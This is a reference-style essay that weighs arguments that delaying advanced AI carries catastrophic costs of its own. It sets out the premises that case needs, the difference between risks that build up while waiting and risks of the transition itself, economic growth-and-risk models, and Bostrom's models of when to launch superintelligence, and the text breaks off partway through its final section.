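# Arguments that slow adoption of advanced AI carries catastrophic risks of its own

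## What is claimed, and the terms it needs

Most public argument about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the dangers of moving fast. Critics ask for delay because companies might build systems they cannot control, or give dangerous tools to people who would misuse them. A smaller group argues that delay is dangerous too. People are dying of diseases that better medicine might cure, and power stations and vehicles add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere every day. If advanced AI could reduce harms like these, delaying it would prolong them. "Advanced AI" here ranges from the most capable systems now in use to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

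In its general form the claim is that inaction is also a choice with risks. A government that holds a technology back for a year has chosen a year of the existing harms, and any fair judgement of the delay has to count them. Few people would dispute that much. The stronger claim, that caution is itself catastrophic, needs five premises:

1. A serious harm is under way and will continue during the delay.
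2. Advanced AI would reduce it.
3. Nothing else would reduce it as soon.
4. The loss from the delay is catastrophic.
5. That loss exceeds the value of the safety that the delay buys.

Later sections test these premises. All five have to hold for the same harm and the same delay, which is harder than it looks. Carbon emissions easily satisfy the first premise. The second requires that AI actually cut emissions, and a better power plant design cuts none unless someone builds the plant. The third fails if solar panels and batteries would have made the same cuts by the same date anyway.

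The fourth and fifth premises are separate because the loss from delay can be terrible and still be smaller than the loss it prevents. Suppose a year's delay causes *D* deaths and lowers the probability of an AI disaster by Δ*p*, and the disaster would kill *L* people. Premise 5 is then the claim that *D* > Δ*p* × *L*. With invented numbers, if the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive and the delay lowers its probability by a tenth of a percentage point, the delay prevents eight million deaths on average. Premise 5 then holds only if the delay causes more than eight million deaths. Nobody knows *D* or Δ*p* precisely, and most of the disagreement is about those two quantities.

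### Slow adoption, slow development and a permanent halt

"Slowing AI" can refer to slower adoption, slower frontier development or a permanent halt, and people on both sides confuse the three. Adoption is the spread of AI systems into use by firms, governments and individuals. A hospital that could use an existing program to help read scans, but doesn't, is slow to adopt. Frontier development is the building of systems more capable than any that exist. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to slow frontier development and proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence permanently and can only gain time to prepare for it. A permanent halt would mean never building such systems.

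Slow adoption, a pause in development and a permanent halt are different things, and an argument against one is often not an argument against the others. If hospitals aren't using software that would help them, they have a reason to start, but that doesn't settle whether a laboratory should train a more powerful model this year. A country could ban the training of stronger systems while promoting the use of today's systems in every clinic. In the long run, though, adoption depends on development, because nobody can adopt a system that hasn't been built. A pause loses the benefits that development would have brought during those years, whereas a permanent halt loses all the benefits the technology would ever have brought, so an objection that treats a five-year pause as a halt greatly overstates the loss.

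### Grades of catastrophe

"Catastrophic" can mean three things. In its weakest sense, it describes something that causes many deaths, such as a disease that kills millions of people in a year while most of the world carries on. A global catastrophe kills or ruins a large share of humanity but allows recovery. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

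Whether a permanent halt to advanced technology belongs in this last grade depends on the definition. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A permanent halt could meet that definition even if everyone lived on in reasonable comfort. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, slides for an economists' meeting, include only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently bring global welfare down to about zero, which excludes a comfortable but stagnant world.

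Premise 4 is easiest to defend in the weakest sense of "catastrophic". Many of the worries about haste concern extinction, so anyone weighing the risks of delay against those of haste has to say how many deaths in the first sense would be as bad as a given chance of extinction.

### State risk and transition risk

Risks also differ in whether waiting increases them. A state risk accumulates for as long as one stays in a vulnerable condition. A family in a house with faulty wiring risks a fire every night, so a fire becomes more likely the longer they put off the repair. A transition risk, also called a step risk, comes from going through a change. A pedestrian faces one when crossing a busy road, and waiting on the pavement for an hour first does not add to it.

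The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as the standard case of a state risk. Unless someone can deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more probable than one by 2029. The hazard rate is the probability that the disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the probability of at least one disaster in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. At 1% a year, that probability is about 9.6% over ten years and nearly 40% over fifty, which is a reason to leave the dangerous state early.

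Transition risk gives no such general reason to hurry or to wait. The pedestrian gains from waiting only if it brings a gap in the traffic. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk, according to the same EA Forum entry. Much of the case against delay is therefore an argument for a trade, in which humanity goes through the dangerous change sooner to spend less time exposed to other risks. Whether the trade is good depends on whether the years before the change make it safer.

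### Externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Carbon emissions are the textbook case. A company that burns coal to make electricity pays for the coal, the plant and the staff, but not for the flood or failed harvest that its carbon dioxide helps to cause, perhaps decades later on another continent. It therefore burns more coal than it would if it paid the full cost, even if nobody involved is malicious or stupid. A carbon price, meaning a tax or a tradable permit, tries to make the company pay the missing cost.

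The idea explains why emissions are a good candidate for premise 1, since the people who could stop them gain little by stopping alone. It also applies to both sides of the debate over the pace of AI. A company that releases a dangerous system suffers only a small part of the damage, and an official who blocks a useful system suffers hardly any of the loss, which falls on patients or customers who may never learn what they missed.

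### The cost of delay in *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom's 2003 essay is an early attempt to estimate the loss from delay, though it is about technology in general and space settlement in particular. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If an advanced civilisation could get 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations a second from each star, and a human mind needs about 10<sup>17</sup>, then each century of delay loses some 10<sup>38</sup> possible lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, Bostrom gives a lower estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star, which is still more than ten trillion possible lives lost a second.

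Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor the greatest possible haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the good future would last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while a one-point better chance of reaching it gains a hundredth, or ten million years. By the same calculation, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one part in a billion.

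On this calculation, premise 5 fails unless delay adds practically no safety or makes the existential danger worse. But the calculation depends on the impersonal view, which counts the value of lives that may or may not come to exist. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, which changes the result. If nobody now alive would live to enjoy the distant future, Bostrom estimates that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living, a loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. If some of them might live that long, for example through a breakthrough against ageing, speed matters a great deal, because they have to survive until the breakthrough arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian then has to balance deaths from old age against deaths in a species-wide disaster, a problem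 Bostrom returned to in a 2026 paper.

The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, whereas Bostrom's title originally referred to the loss from doing so late.

### The "underuse" of AI

A more modest version of the worry, about adoption, comes from the ethics of technology. Cowls and Floridi (2018), in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, discuss the opportunity costs of underusing AI alongside the risks of misusing it. A few months later, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) developed the idea in *AI4People*, written for a European initiative of the same name. They list ways a society can end up with too little AI: fear, ignorance, clumsy regulation, too little investment, or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. This underuse is usually well-intentioned,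 and it often happens because people fear overuse or misuse.

Floridi and colleagues treat climate change as a coordination problem, which can be solved only if everyone with a stake cooperates. They suggest that AI could help societies keep to emission cuts they had chosen for themselves, much as an alarm clock helps a person get up when they planned to, but they warn that the same systems could erode people's ability to decide for themselves.

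*AI4People* warns of "significant opportunity costs", which are much less severe than catastrophe, so it doesn't support premise 4. The paper defines "use" as good uses of AI, which makes underuse a loss by definition but doesn't show whether a particular restriction causes underuse or prevents misuse. Floridi and colleagues also expect the public to accept AI only where people see real benefits and believe that someone can prevent or limit the risks, in which case some safeguards would speed up adoption.

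### Precaution and Sunstein's objection

Advocates of delay often appeal to some form of the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further by calling for precautionary measures and placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

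The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version of the principle as sensible, even a truism. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that such a rule forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them, a problem known as "drug lag". A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a meltdown but probably means burning more coal. The expense of regulation may itself cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites, but does not endorse, an estimate of one death for every $7.25 million spent.

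According to Sunstein, people fail to notice the problem partly because of loss aversion. They see a harm caused by a new technology as a loss, but hardly notice a benefit that never arrives. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human meddling.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of precaution accuse Sunstein of attacking a straw man, because most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. One can compare the risks and guard against the larger. This reply is fair, but it concedes that caution is not the right choice by default and depends on that comparison.

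The choice of decision rule can reverse the answer. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover unaided or die regardless. The lake's death counts as −12, and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5. Maximin means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which is leaving the lake alone (−12) rather than treating it (−17). Minimax regret means comparing each option with the best choice available in the same circumstances, then choosing the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing could fall short by 7, if the treatment would have worked, while treating the lake could fall short by only 5, so the choice is to treat it. Hansson regards maximin as the properly precautionary rule. Others prefer minimax regret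 because it gives weight to forgone benefits, which critics of delay want counted.

Sunstein's objection does not justify faster adoption either, because a rule against every risky delay would be as paralysing as a rule against every risky technology, and for the same reason.

The dispute became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower frontier development. A columnist agreed in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. President Trump objected that China would catch up, and Beijing dismissed the calls as fearmongering, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Some commentators also opposed a slowdown, including Kumar (2026) in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*.

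## The argument that other dangers build up while we wait

Other dangers would continue during a pause in AI development. Countries would keep their nuclear weapons, biologists would keep learning how to alter viruses, and the climate would keep warming. If superintelligence could protect people from dangers like these, delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. The argument can appeal even to people who care only about the survival of humanity.

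### The order in which dangerous technologies arrive

In chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks which dangerous technologies humanity should want first. His main example is advanced nanotechnology, which might let people build almost anything atom by atom, including weapons. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions, because nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. If superintelligence came first and went well, humanity would face only one, because the superintelligence could help defend against nanotechnology. The same argument applies to engineered pandemics.

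Suppose the arrival of superintelligence carries a 10% chance of extinction whenever it happens, and nanotechnology carries a 5% chance unless a superintelligence is there to guard against it. (Both numbers are invented.) If superintelligence comes first, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Superintelligence is the more dangerous technology in this example, but it should still come first because humanity faces its risk in either order.

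Bostrom points out that this conclusion depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. He expects it to become less dangerous over several decades, because people would have longer to work out how to control it. In the example, if waiting cut its risk from 10% to less than about 5.3%, humanity would do better to let nanotechnology come first.

The argument also holds only if the delay changes whether superintelligence or the other danger arrives first. If engineered pandemics are forty years away, a three-year pause in AI does not change which comes first. The research that leads to superintelligence could also make the other danger arrive sooner, because an AI system that helps biologists design vaccines might help somebody design a pathogen.

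### Adding up the risk of each year

Nuclear weapons already exist, so we can no longer choose to develop advanced AI before them, and the risk added by waiting depends on how long people stay exposed to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this situation in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They credit Bostrom and, more recently, the philosopher Toby Ord with making the basic point informally.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The probability of survival is e<sup>−*X*</sup>, where *X* is the sum of the hazard rates for all the years. If the world spends 100 years in a stage of development with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, *X* is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. If it gets through the same stage in 50 years, *X* is 0.1 and the chance is 90%.

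This holds even if the next stage is more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress then brings the danger sooner, so acceleration looks reckless to the people living through it. But humanity was going to pass through that stage anyway, and passing through it quickly means fewer years at the high hazard rate. A boom followed by a slump is different, because the world reaches a more dangerous level of technology, falls back, and has to pass through that level again later.

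If the dangers never diminish, *X* grows without limit, and a catastrophe is certain eventually at any speed. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite. For example, if the rate is 0.2% a year for the first fifty years and halves at the start of each later fifty-year period, *X* never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 82%.

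So Trammell and Aschenbrenner can argue that moving faster is at least as safe as moving slower. If catastrophe is inevitable, hurrying can't make it more probable, and if safety lies ahead, hurrying gets people there sooner. I would be wary of applying this to any real technology yet, because it makes the big assumption that only the level of technology affects the hazard. They go on to relax that assumption.

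### Why the danger might fall as people get richer

Nothing so far shows that safety lies ahead. Over the past century, technology has arguably made it easier to destroy humanity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers mostly assert that the present "time of perils" is temporary without defending the claim.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's defence borrows from environmental economics. As a poor country industrialises, its air gets dirtier because people need income more than clean air. Once they are rich enough, they pay for filters and accept stricter laws, and the air gets cleaner. Economists call this rise and fall in pollution an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which people first accept dangerous technologies for the sake of income and later give up income for safety.

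In the model, technology of level *A* lets people consume at most *A*. A planner chooses the fraction *x* that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × *A*<sup>α</sup> × *x*<sup>β</sup>,

where δ̄ is a constant and β is greater than α, which is greater than zero. With *x* fixed, better technology makes the world more dangerous. But if people hold their consumption steady and put all the gains from better technology into safety, the hazard falls, because β is larger than α.

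Whether the planner does enough of this depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, written as γ in the model. If γ is above 1, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to them by more than half, but they still value staying alive. As people get richer, they therefore give up a growing share of their income for safety, the hazard falls towards zero, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, and catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence for values above 1.

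The planner need not care much about distant generations. With discount and growth rates of 2% a year, γ at 1.5 and a present hazard rate of about 0.1% a year, the simulation gives humanity roughly a 65% chance of surviving from now on. The simulation starts in 1949, and the hazard peaks around the middle of this century. Several of these values were chosen to make the illustration clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

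In the same simulation, a sudden leap of ten years in all technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Ten years of standing still at a hazard of 0.1% a year, followed by a return to normal growth, would lower it by about 0.6 points. If the safety gained by waiting would raise the chance of survival by more than that loss, the world should wait, even if everything else in the model is right.

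The premise that richer people value safety more can also support a different policy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats standard growth models and the data as reasons to take seriously the view that safety now deserves more attention than faster growth. That could mean putting additional effort into something other than speeding up science, without necessarily slowing it down.

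### How the claim changed between versions

Aschenbrenner set out the first version in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). In that model and in the working paper that followed in 2020, society divides its workers and scientists between producing consumer goods and improving safety. Faster growth raises the danger at first but lowers it in the long run, and even a short stagnation could "substantially curtail the future of humanity". But if the danger grows much faster with the size of the economy than safety work can reduce it, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

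Trammell, who had supervised the fellowship project, joined as co-author for the 2024 versions. Their main model takes the growth of technology as given and focuses on how people respond to its dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also narrowed the claim to a "sector-neutral acceleration", which speeds up every kind of technology together. They added a discussion of transition risk, on which their answer is much less definite.

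In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead look for the growth rate that would minimize total risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below it, they argue, faster growth would improve both prosperity and the chance of survival. Above it, faster growth would increase prosperity at the expense of survival, so the result supports speeding up only if we already know that growth is below the risk-minimizing rate.

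### What stagnation would mean

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that technological progress might stall even if nobody chooses to stop it. Finding new ideas takes more and more researchers, and falling birth rates may shrink the population they come from. If technology stalled when people could make terrible weapons but couldn't defend against them, humanity would run the same risk every year until a catastrophe happened. MacAskill compares this to climbing a cliff without a rope, where a climber who stays put will tire and fall, so it is safest to keep going to the top. AI could end the stagnation by doing the work of the missing researchers.

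Aschenbrenner makes the same case for general readers in *The Risks of Stagnation*, published in Works in Progress. He expects a nuclear war or an environmental disaster to end a stagnant world eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The danger might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the twentieth century again. If the world kept being sent back, they would presumably fail to survive one of the repeats.

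One reader of the 2019 draft, riceissa, doubted that a stagnant world would be so dangerous, since without new inventions there would be no new ways to kill everyone and the hazard should drop close to zero. Trammell replied, in the discussion under leopold's post, that most of the present hazard probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. As an illustration, he suggested that if the hazard is 1% a century now, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%. If he is wrong and most of the danger comes from ongoing research, standing still is much safer than the model implies.

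Another problem is that humanity may face little danger today but much more ahead, in which case stagnation could be the better choice. A reader made this point in the comments on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, giving the existential risk from AGI as the example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hazard today is 0.01% a year and that going through the more dangerous period carries a 50% chance of extinction. Humanity could stagnate for nearly 7,000 years before it had run the same total risk. Stagnating forever would still end in disaster, but humanity would have a long time to find another way forward.

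No proposal for a pause of a few years amounts to stagnation in MacAskill's sense. At a hazard of 0.2% a year, five more years in the same condition would lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. And if the pause covers only frontier AI, medicine and energy technology can keep improving, so the world wouldn't stay in the same condition. MacAskill's argument is much stronger against a permanent halt, which could remove the best hope of restarting growth if the supply of human researchers does run out.

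### When the danger comes from the change itself

All of this concerns state risk, but some of the danger from AI may be transition risk, which speed affects differently. The economist Li Gan treats the two separately in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), explaining that a slowdown adds months of exposure to the models already in use but leaves the danger of each advance unchanged. During a complete pause, nobody makes a dangerous advance, but the existing models can still do harm.

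People who use the growth model to argue for faster AI can easily overlook this difference. In *AI acceleration*, a newsletter writer imagines that safe AI takes ten steps to develop and says that completing them in five years rather than twenty means less time exposed to AI's risks. That is right if the risk builds up with each year. But if each step has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through all ten, whether they take five years or twenty.

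Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for a third possibility, in which rushing makes the steps themselves more dangerous. In their model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, as in the ten-step example. If ζ is below 1, going faster still lowers the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard in each year and halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles. A 90% chance of human survival would then fall to 82%. A high ζ seems plausible if developers learn how one system fails only after they have started building the next, and less plausible if each advance is dangerous for reasons that study would not reveal.

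A planner who reacts to the danger can change this result. Faster development gives the planner more reason to spend on safety, and once that spending is under way, acceleration lowers total risk for any ζ below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the values in the simulation above, that limit is 5, which would justify a lot of acceleration. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their formula often understates the cost of safety during rapid development. One system for finding viruses in wastewater protects against many biological experiments at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI probably needs both shared and separate safety measures. A better way of inspecting what happens inside a model could help every developer, but someone still has to test each new model.

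Where both state risk and transition risk exist, the safest speed is a compromise. Web Smith quotes the December 2025 paper on this point in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, and the growth rate that minimises total risk may be finite. But "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive", because at zero growth the world stays in its present danger for ever.

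Smith takes this to mean that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The quoted passage doesn't support that. A positive growth rate could be a tenth of today's, and the result compares permanent growth rates, so it doesn't rule out pausing for three years and then resuming. If there were no state risk, stopping permanently would be safest, because humanity would never reach the dangerous experiments.

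### Whether rivals would buy the safety they can afford

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objects that the model behind the Kuznets curve treats policy as the decision of one global body weighing consumption against danger. He describes this as "assuming away approximately all of the problem" in a comment that a reader quoted in the discussion of leopold's draft.

A body like that would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. It would have prepared for a new coronavirus after the SARS outbreak, and it would fund far more research on renewable energy and AI safety. The world has done none of this, and Shulman doesn't blame poverty. Even the largest country contains only a small part of humanity, so most of the benefit of its precautions goes to foreigners. Politicians focus on their terms of office. States also buy dangerous weapons because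 they fear a rival will otherwise conquer them, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. Growth could even give both sides more to spend on the arms race.

I think this objection seriously weakens the claim that wealth will bring safety, but it weakens the simpler calculation about years of exposure less, because that calculation involves no planner. Without a planner, however, the calculation gives no reason to expect the danger to fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that acceleration in that case rests on "the blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

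They concede in the 2024 paper that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of speed, but reply that policy only has to respond to the danger eventually. Even a government that is slow to act has more to spend and more to lose as its citizens get richer, so a policy failure would have to be severe and long-lasting to outweigh the gain. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), report the curve as other researchers' result and note that a lack of coordination could stop it from turning down. In their own numerical analysis, they instead assume that the extinction hazard keeps rising with consumption, in one version up to a ceiling.

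One could also answer Shulman by blaming impatience rather than rivalry, but his later work makes this answer less convincing. Present voters get little from protecting people who will live in 2500, and the model already includes impatience through its discount rate. However, Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on concern for the distant future, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the chapter as an argument that present policy is far from optimal even for a society that discounts the future in the usual way. If governments are neglecting precautions whose benefits to their own citizens exceed the costs, something other than impatience is holding them back, and more income may not fix the problem.

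It would be odd to use the model to argue against regulation, because one of the main ways growth lowers risk in the model is by making regulation severe sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point and distance themselves from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* they think could be read as opposing severe limits at any time.

### Speeding up AI is not speeding up everything

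In the growth model, all technologies advance together, so vaccines advance along with pathogens, and methods of controlling AI advance along with AI. A decision to train frontier models faster does not advance all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than changing the speed of all research.

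They give an example in which speeding up technology but not protections is fatal. The hazard rises with the level of technology but falls as protective institutions and policies improve at their own pace. In year *t*, those protections divide the hazard by (1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>0.5</sup>, the yearly hazards add up to 2 and the chance of surviving for good is e<sup>−2</sup>, about 14%. If technology instead grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup> while protections improve at the same pace as before, the sum is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. (Many other pairs of exponents give the same result.) Advocates of slower AI believe something like this about the real world. Treaties take years to negotiate, and if research on controlling AI needs time more than it needs money, faster AI development will outpace it.

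In *ai risks are not fundamentally unique*, a critic of pauses denies that AI is such a special case. Simple growth models predict that once AI can do people's work, the economy will grow ten times as fast or more, with AI behind nearly all of that growth. The critic argues that stopping AI would then be like stopping technology altogether, and compares a pause today to a pause in electricity in 1880.

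If the growth forecast is right, a long halt would do more harm, since most new vaccines and clean power plants would depend on AI. But that doesn't mean accelerating AI would be balanced. Researchers could use the same systems to strengthen defences first or to invent new weapons first, and the growth model excludes that choice by assuming a fixed path. The comparison with electricity in 1880 also isn't very helpful for anyone who thinks a single AI system might kill everyone.

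### Whether progress also brings the end forward

Ord raises a more basic difficulty in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If humanity reached every future achievement a year earlier, but progress also brought its end forward by a year, it would gain no extra time at the highest level it ever attains. People usually assume it would gain a year at that level, but this is true only if humanity's end date stays the same.

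Suppose the present year is worth 1 and the last year of a long and improving history is worth 100. Advancing progress by a year means skipping the present year and having each later one arrive a year sooner. If humanity's end has a fixed date, perhaps because of a natural event that no technology could prevent, this leaves room for one more year at the end, also worth about 100, so the net gain is about 99. But if humanity will destroy itself with a particular invention, advancing progress by a year also brings that invention a year sooner, and the only effect is to lose a year worth 1.

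This affects the cases in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed makes no difference. If humanity must draw the same ten risky inventions from an urn, drawing them faster doesn't change the chance of survival but brings any disaster forward. If catastrophe is certain in the long run, hurrying can't make it more probable, but it can deprive people of many good years beforehand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise a similar effect when γ is below 1. Acceleration can then shorten civilisation's expected life, because people could otherwise have stayed at a primitive and fairly safe level for a very long time.

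Speed can still do some good against dangers that accumulate by the year. Getting out of a nuclear standoff sooner removes years in which a war could have started, which may lengthen human history rather than merely bring its events forward. Most natural dangers give little reason to hurry, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that they threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years. The case for haste therefore rests on human-made dangers, which progress may be adding to as well as removing.

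Ord concludes that nobody knows enough about the link between progress and extinction to rely on the usual argument for going faster. He suggests either studying that link or trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, to change humanity's direction as well as its speed. By that standard, someone who wants superintelligence sooner for the sake of survival has to name the danger it would remove and explain why people couldn't remove it by safer means.

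## The argument from the deaths of people now alive

Someone who cares only about people now alive has another reason to want superintelligence soon. Nearly all of those people will die within a century unless medicine changes radically, and the longer that change takes, the more of them will die before it comes. Bostrom raised this problem in *Astronomical Waste* and left it open. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks how large a risk of extinction such a person should accept and how long they should wait to reduce it.

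About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. A superintelligence might speed up medical research enough to restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against building superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He thinks bypass surgery for severe heart disease is a better comparison for building superintelligence than Russian roulette, which critics of AI often use. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient runs a small risk every day, and the risks add up. Whether and when to operate depends on how fast the disease is advancing, how many years a success would add, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

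### The highest risk worth taking

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. People who face a constant yearly probability of death *m* live for 1/*m* more years on average, and a weight *q* allows for how good those years are. With 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after it, never launching is worth *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub> and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. Launching is better if

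*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>).

Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He also assumes that after a successful launch everybody would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and so would live another 1,400 years on average. If those years are no better than present ones, the limit on *x* is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If success also made life twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

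Here *x* is the probability of extinction. The tolerable chance of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be even higher, because such a system might not kill everyone. Bostrom notes that the economist Charles Jones had already found, in a model of economic growth, that the prospect of lower death rates greatly raises the extinction risk worth accepting.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If *r* is the continuous rate of that decline (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), people now alive can expect the longest lives if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

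*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

A year's wait lowers the risk by roughly *r* × *p*, but a fraction *m*<sub>0</sub> of people die before the launch, which they would have had only a 1 − *p* chance of surviving. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss. With 40 and 1,400 years and a 10% yearly fall in risk, the two are equal at a risk of about 19%. The wait is therefore 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%. If it starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

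Slower safety progress justifies a longer wait only up to a point. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 1.7 years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, and 3.9 years if it removes half. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once, because too many people would die waiting for a small improvement.

Bostrom then changes what a year of life is worth. A 3% discount rate makes each future year count for about 3% less than the one before, so the distant centuries that a successful launch would add lose most of their value. Without any safety progress, the limit on acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44%. He next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which makes people keener to get there. Finally he adds risk aversion, using a value from health economics at which doubling a person's remaining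 life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. These are some of the resulting delays, from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch at once |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
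| Life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | launch at once |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The middle column gives some support to advocates of a pause. Someone who thinks superintelligence would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that research can cut the danger by a tenth each year, should want to wait about seven to eleven years even if they care only about people now alive. But with all the assumptions in the table, the chance of extinction at the end of the wait would still be about 21%.

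### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Until then, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Bostrom therefore divides the future into a period before anyone can build AGI and a possible pause between building it and putting it into wide use. He expects fast progress at the start of that pause, when researchers can study the system and use it in their work, and much slower progress after they have solved the easier problems.

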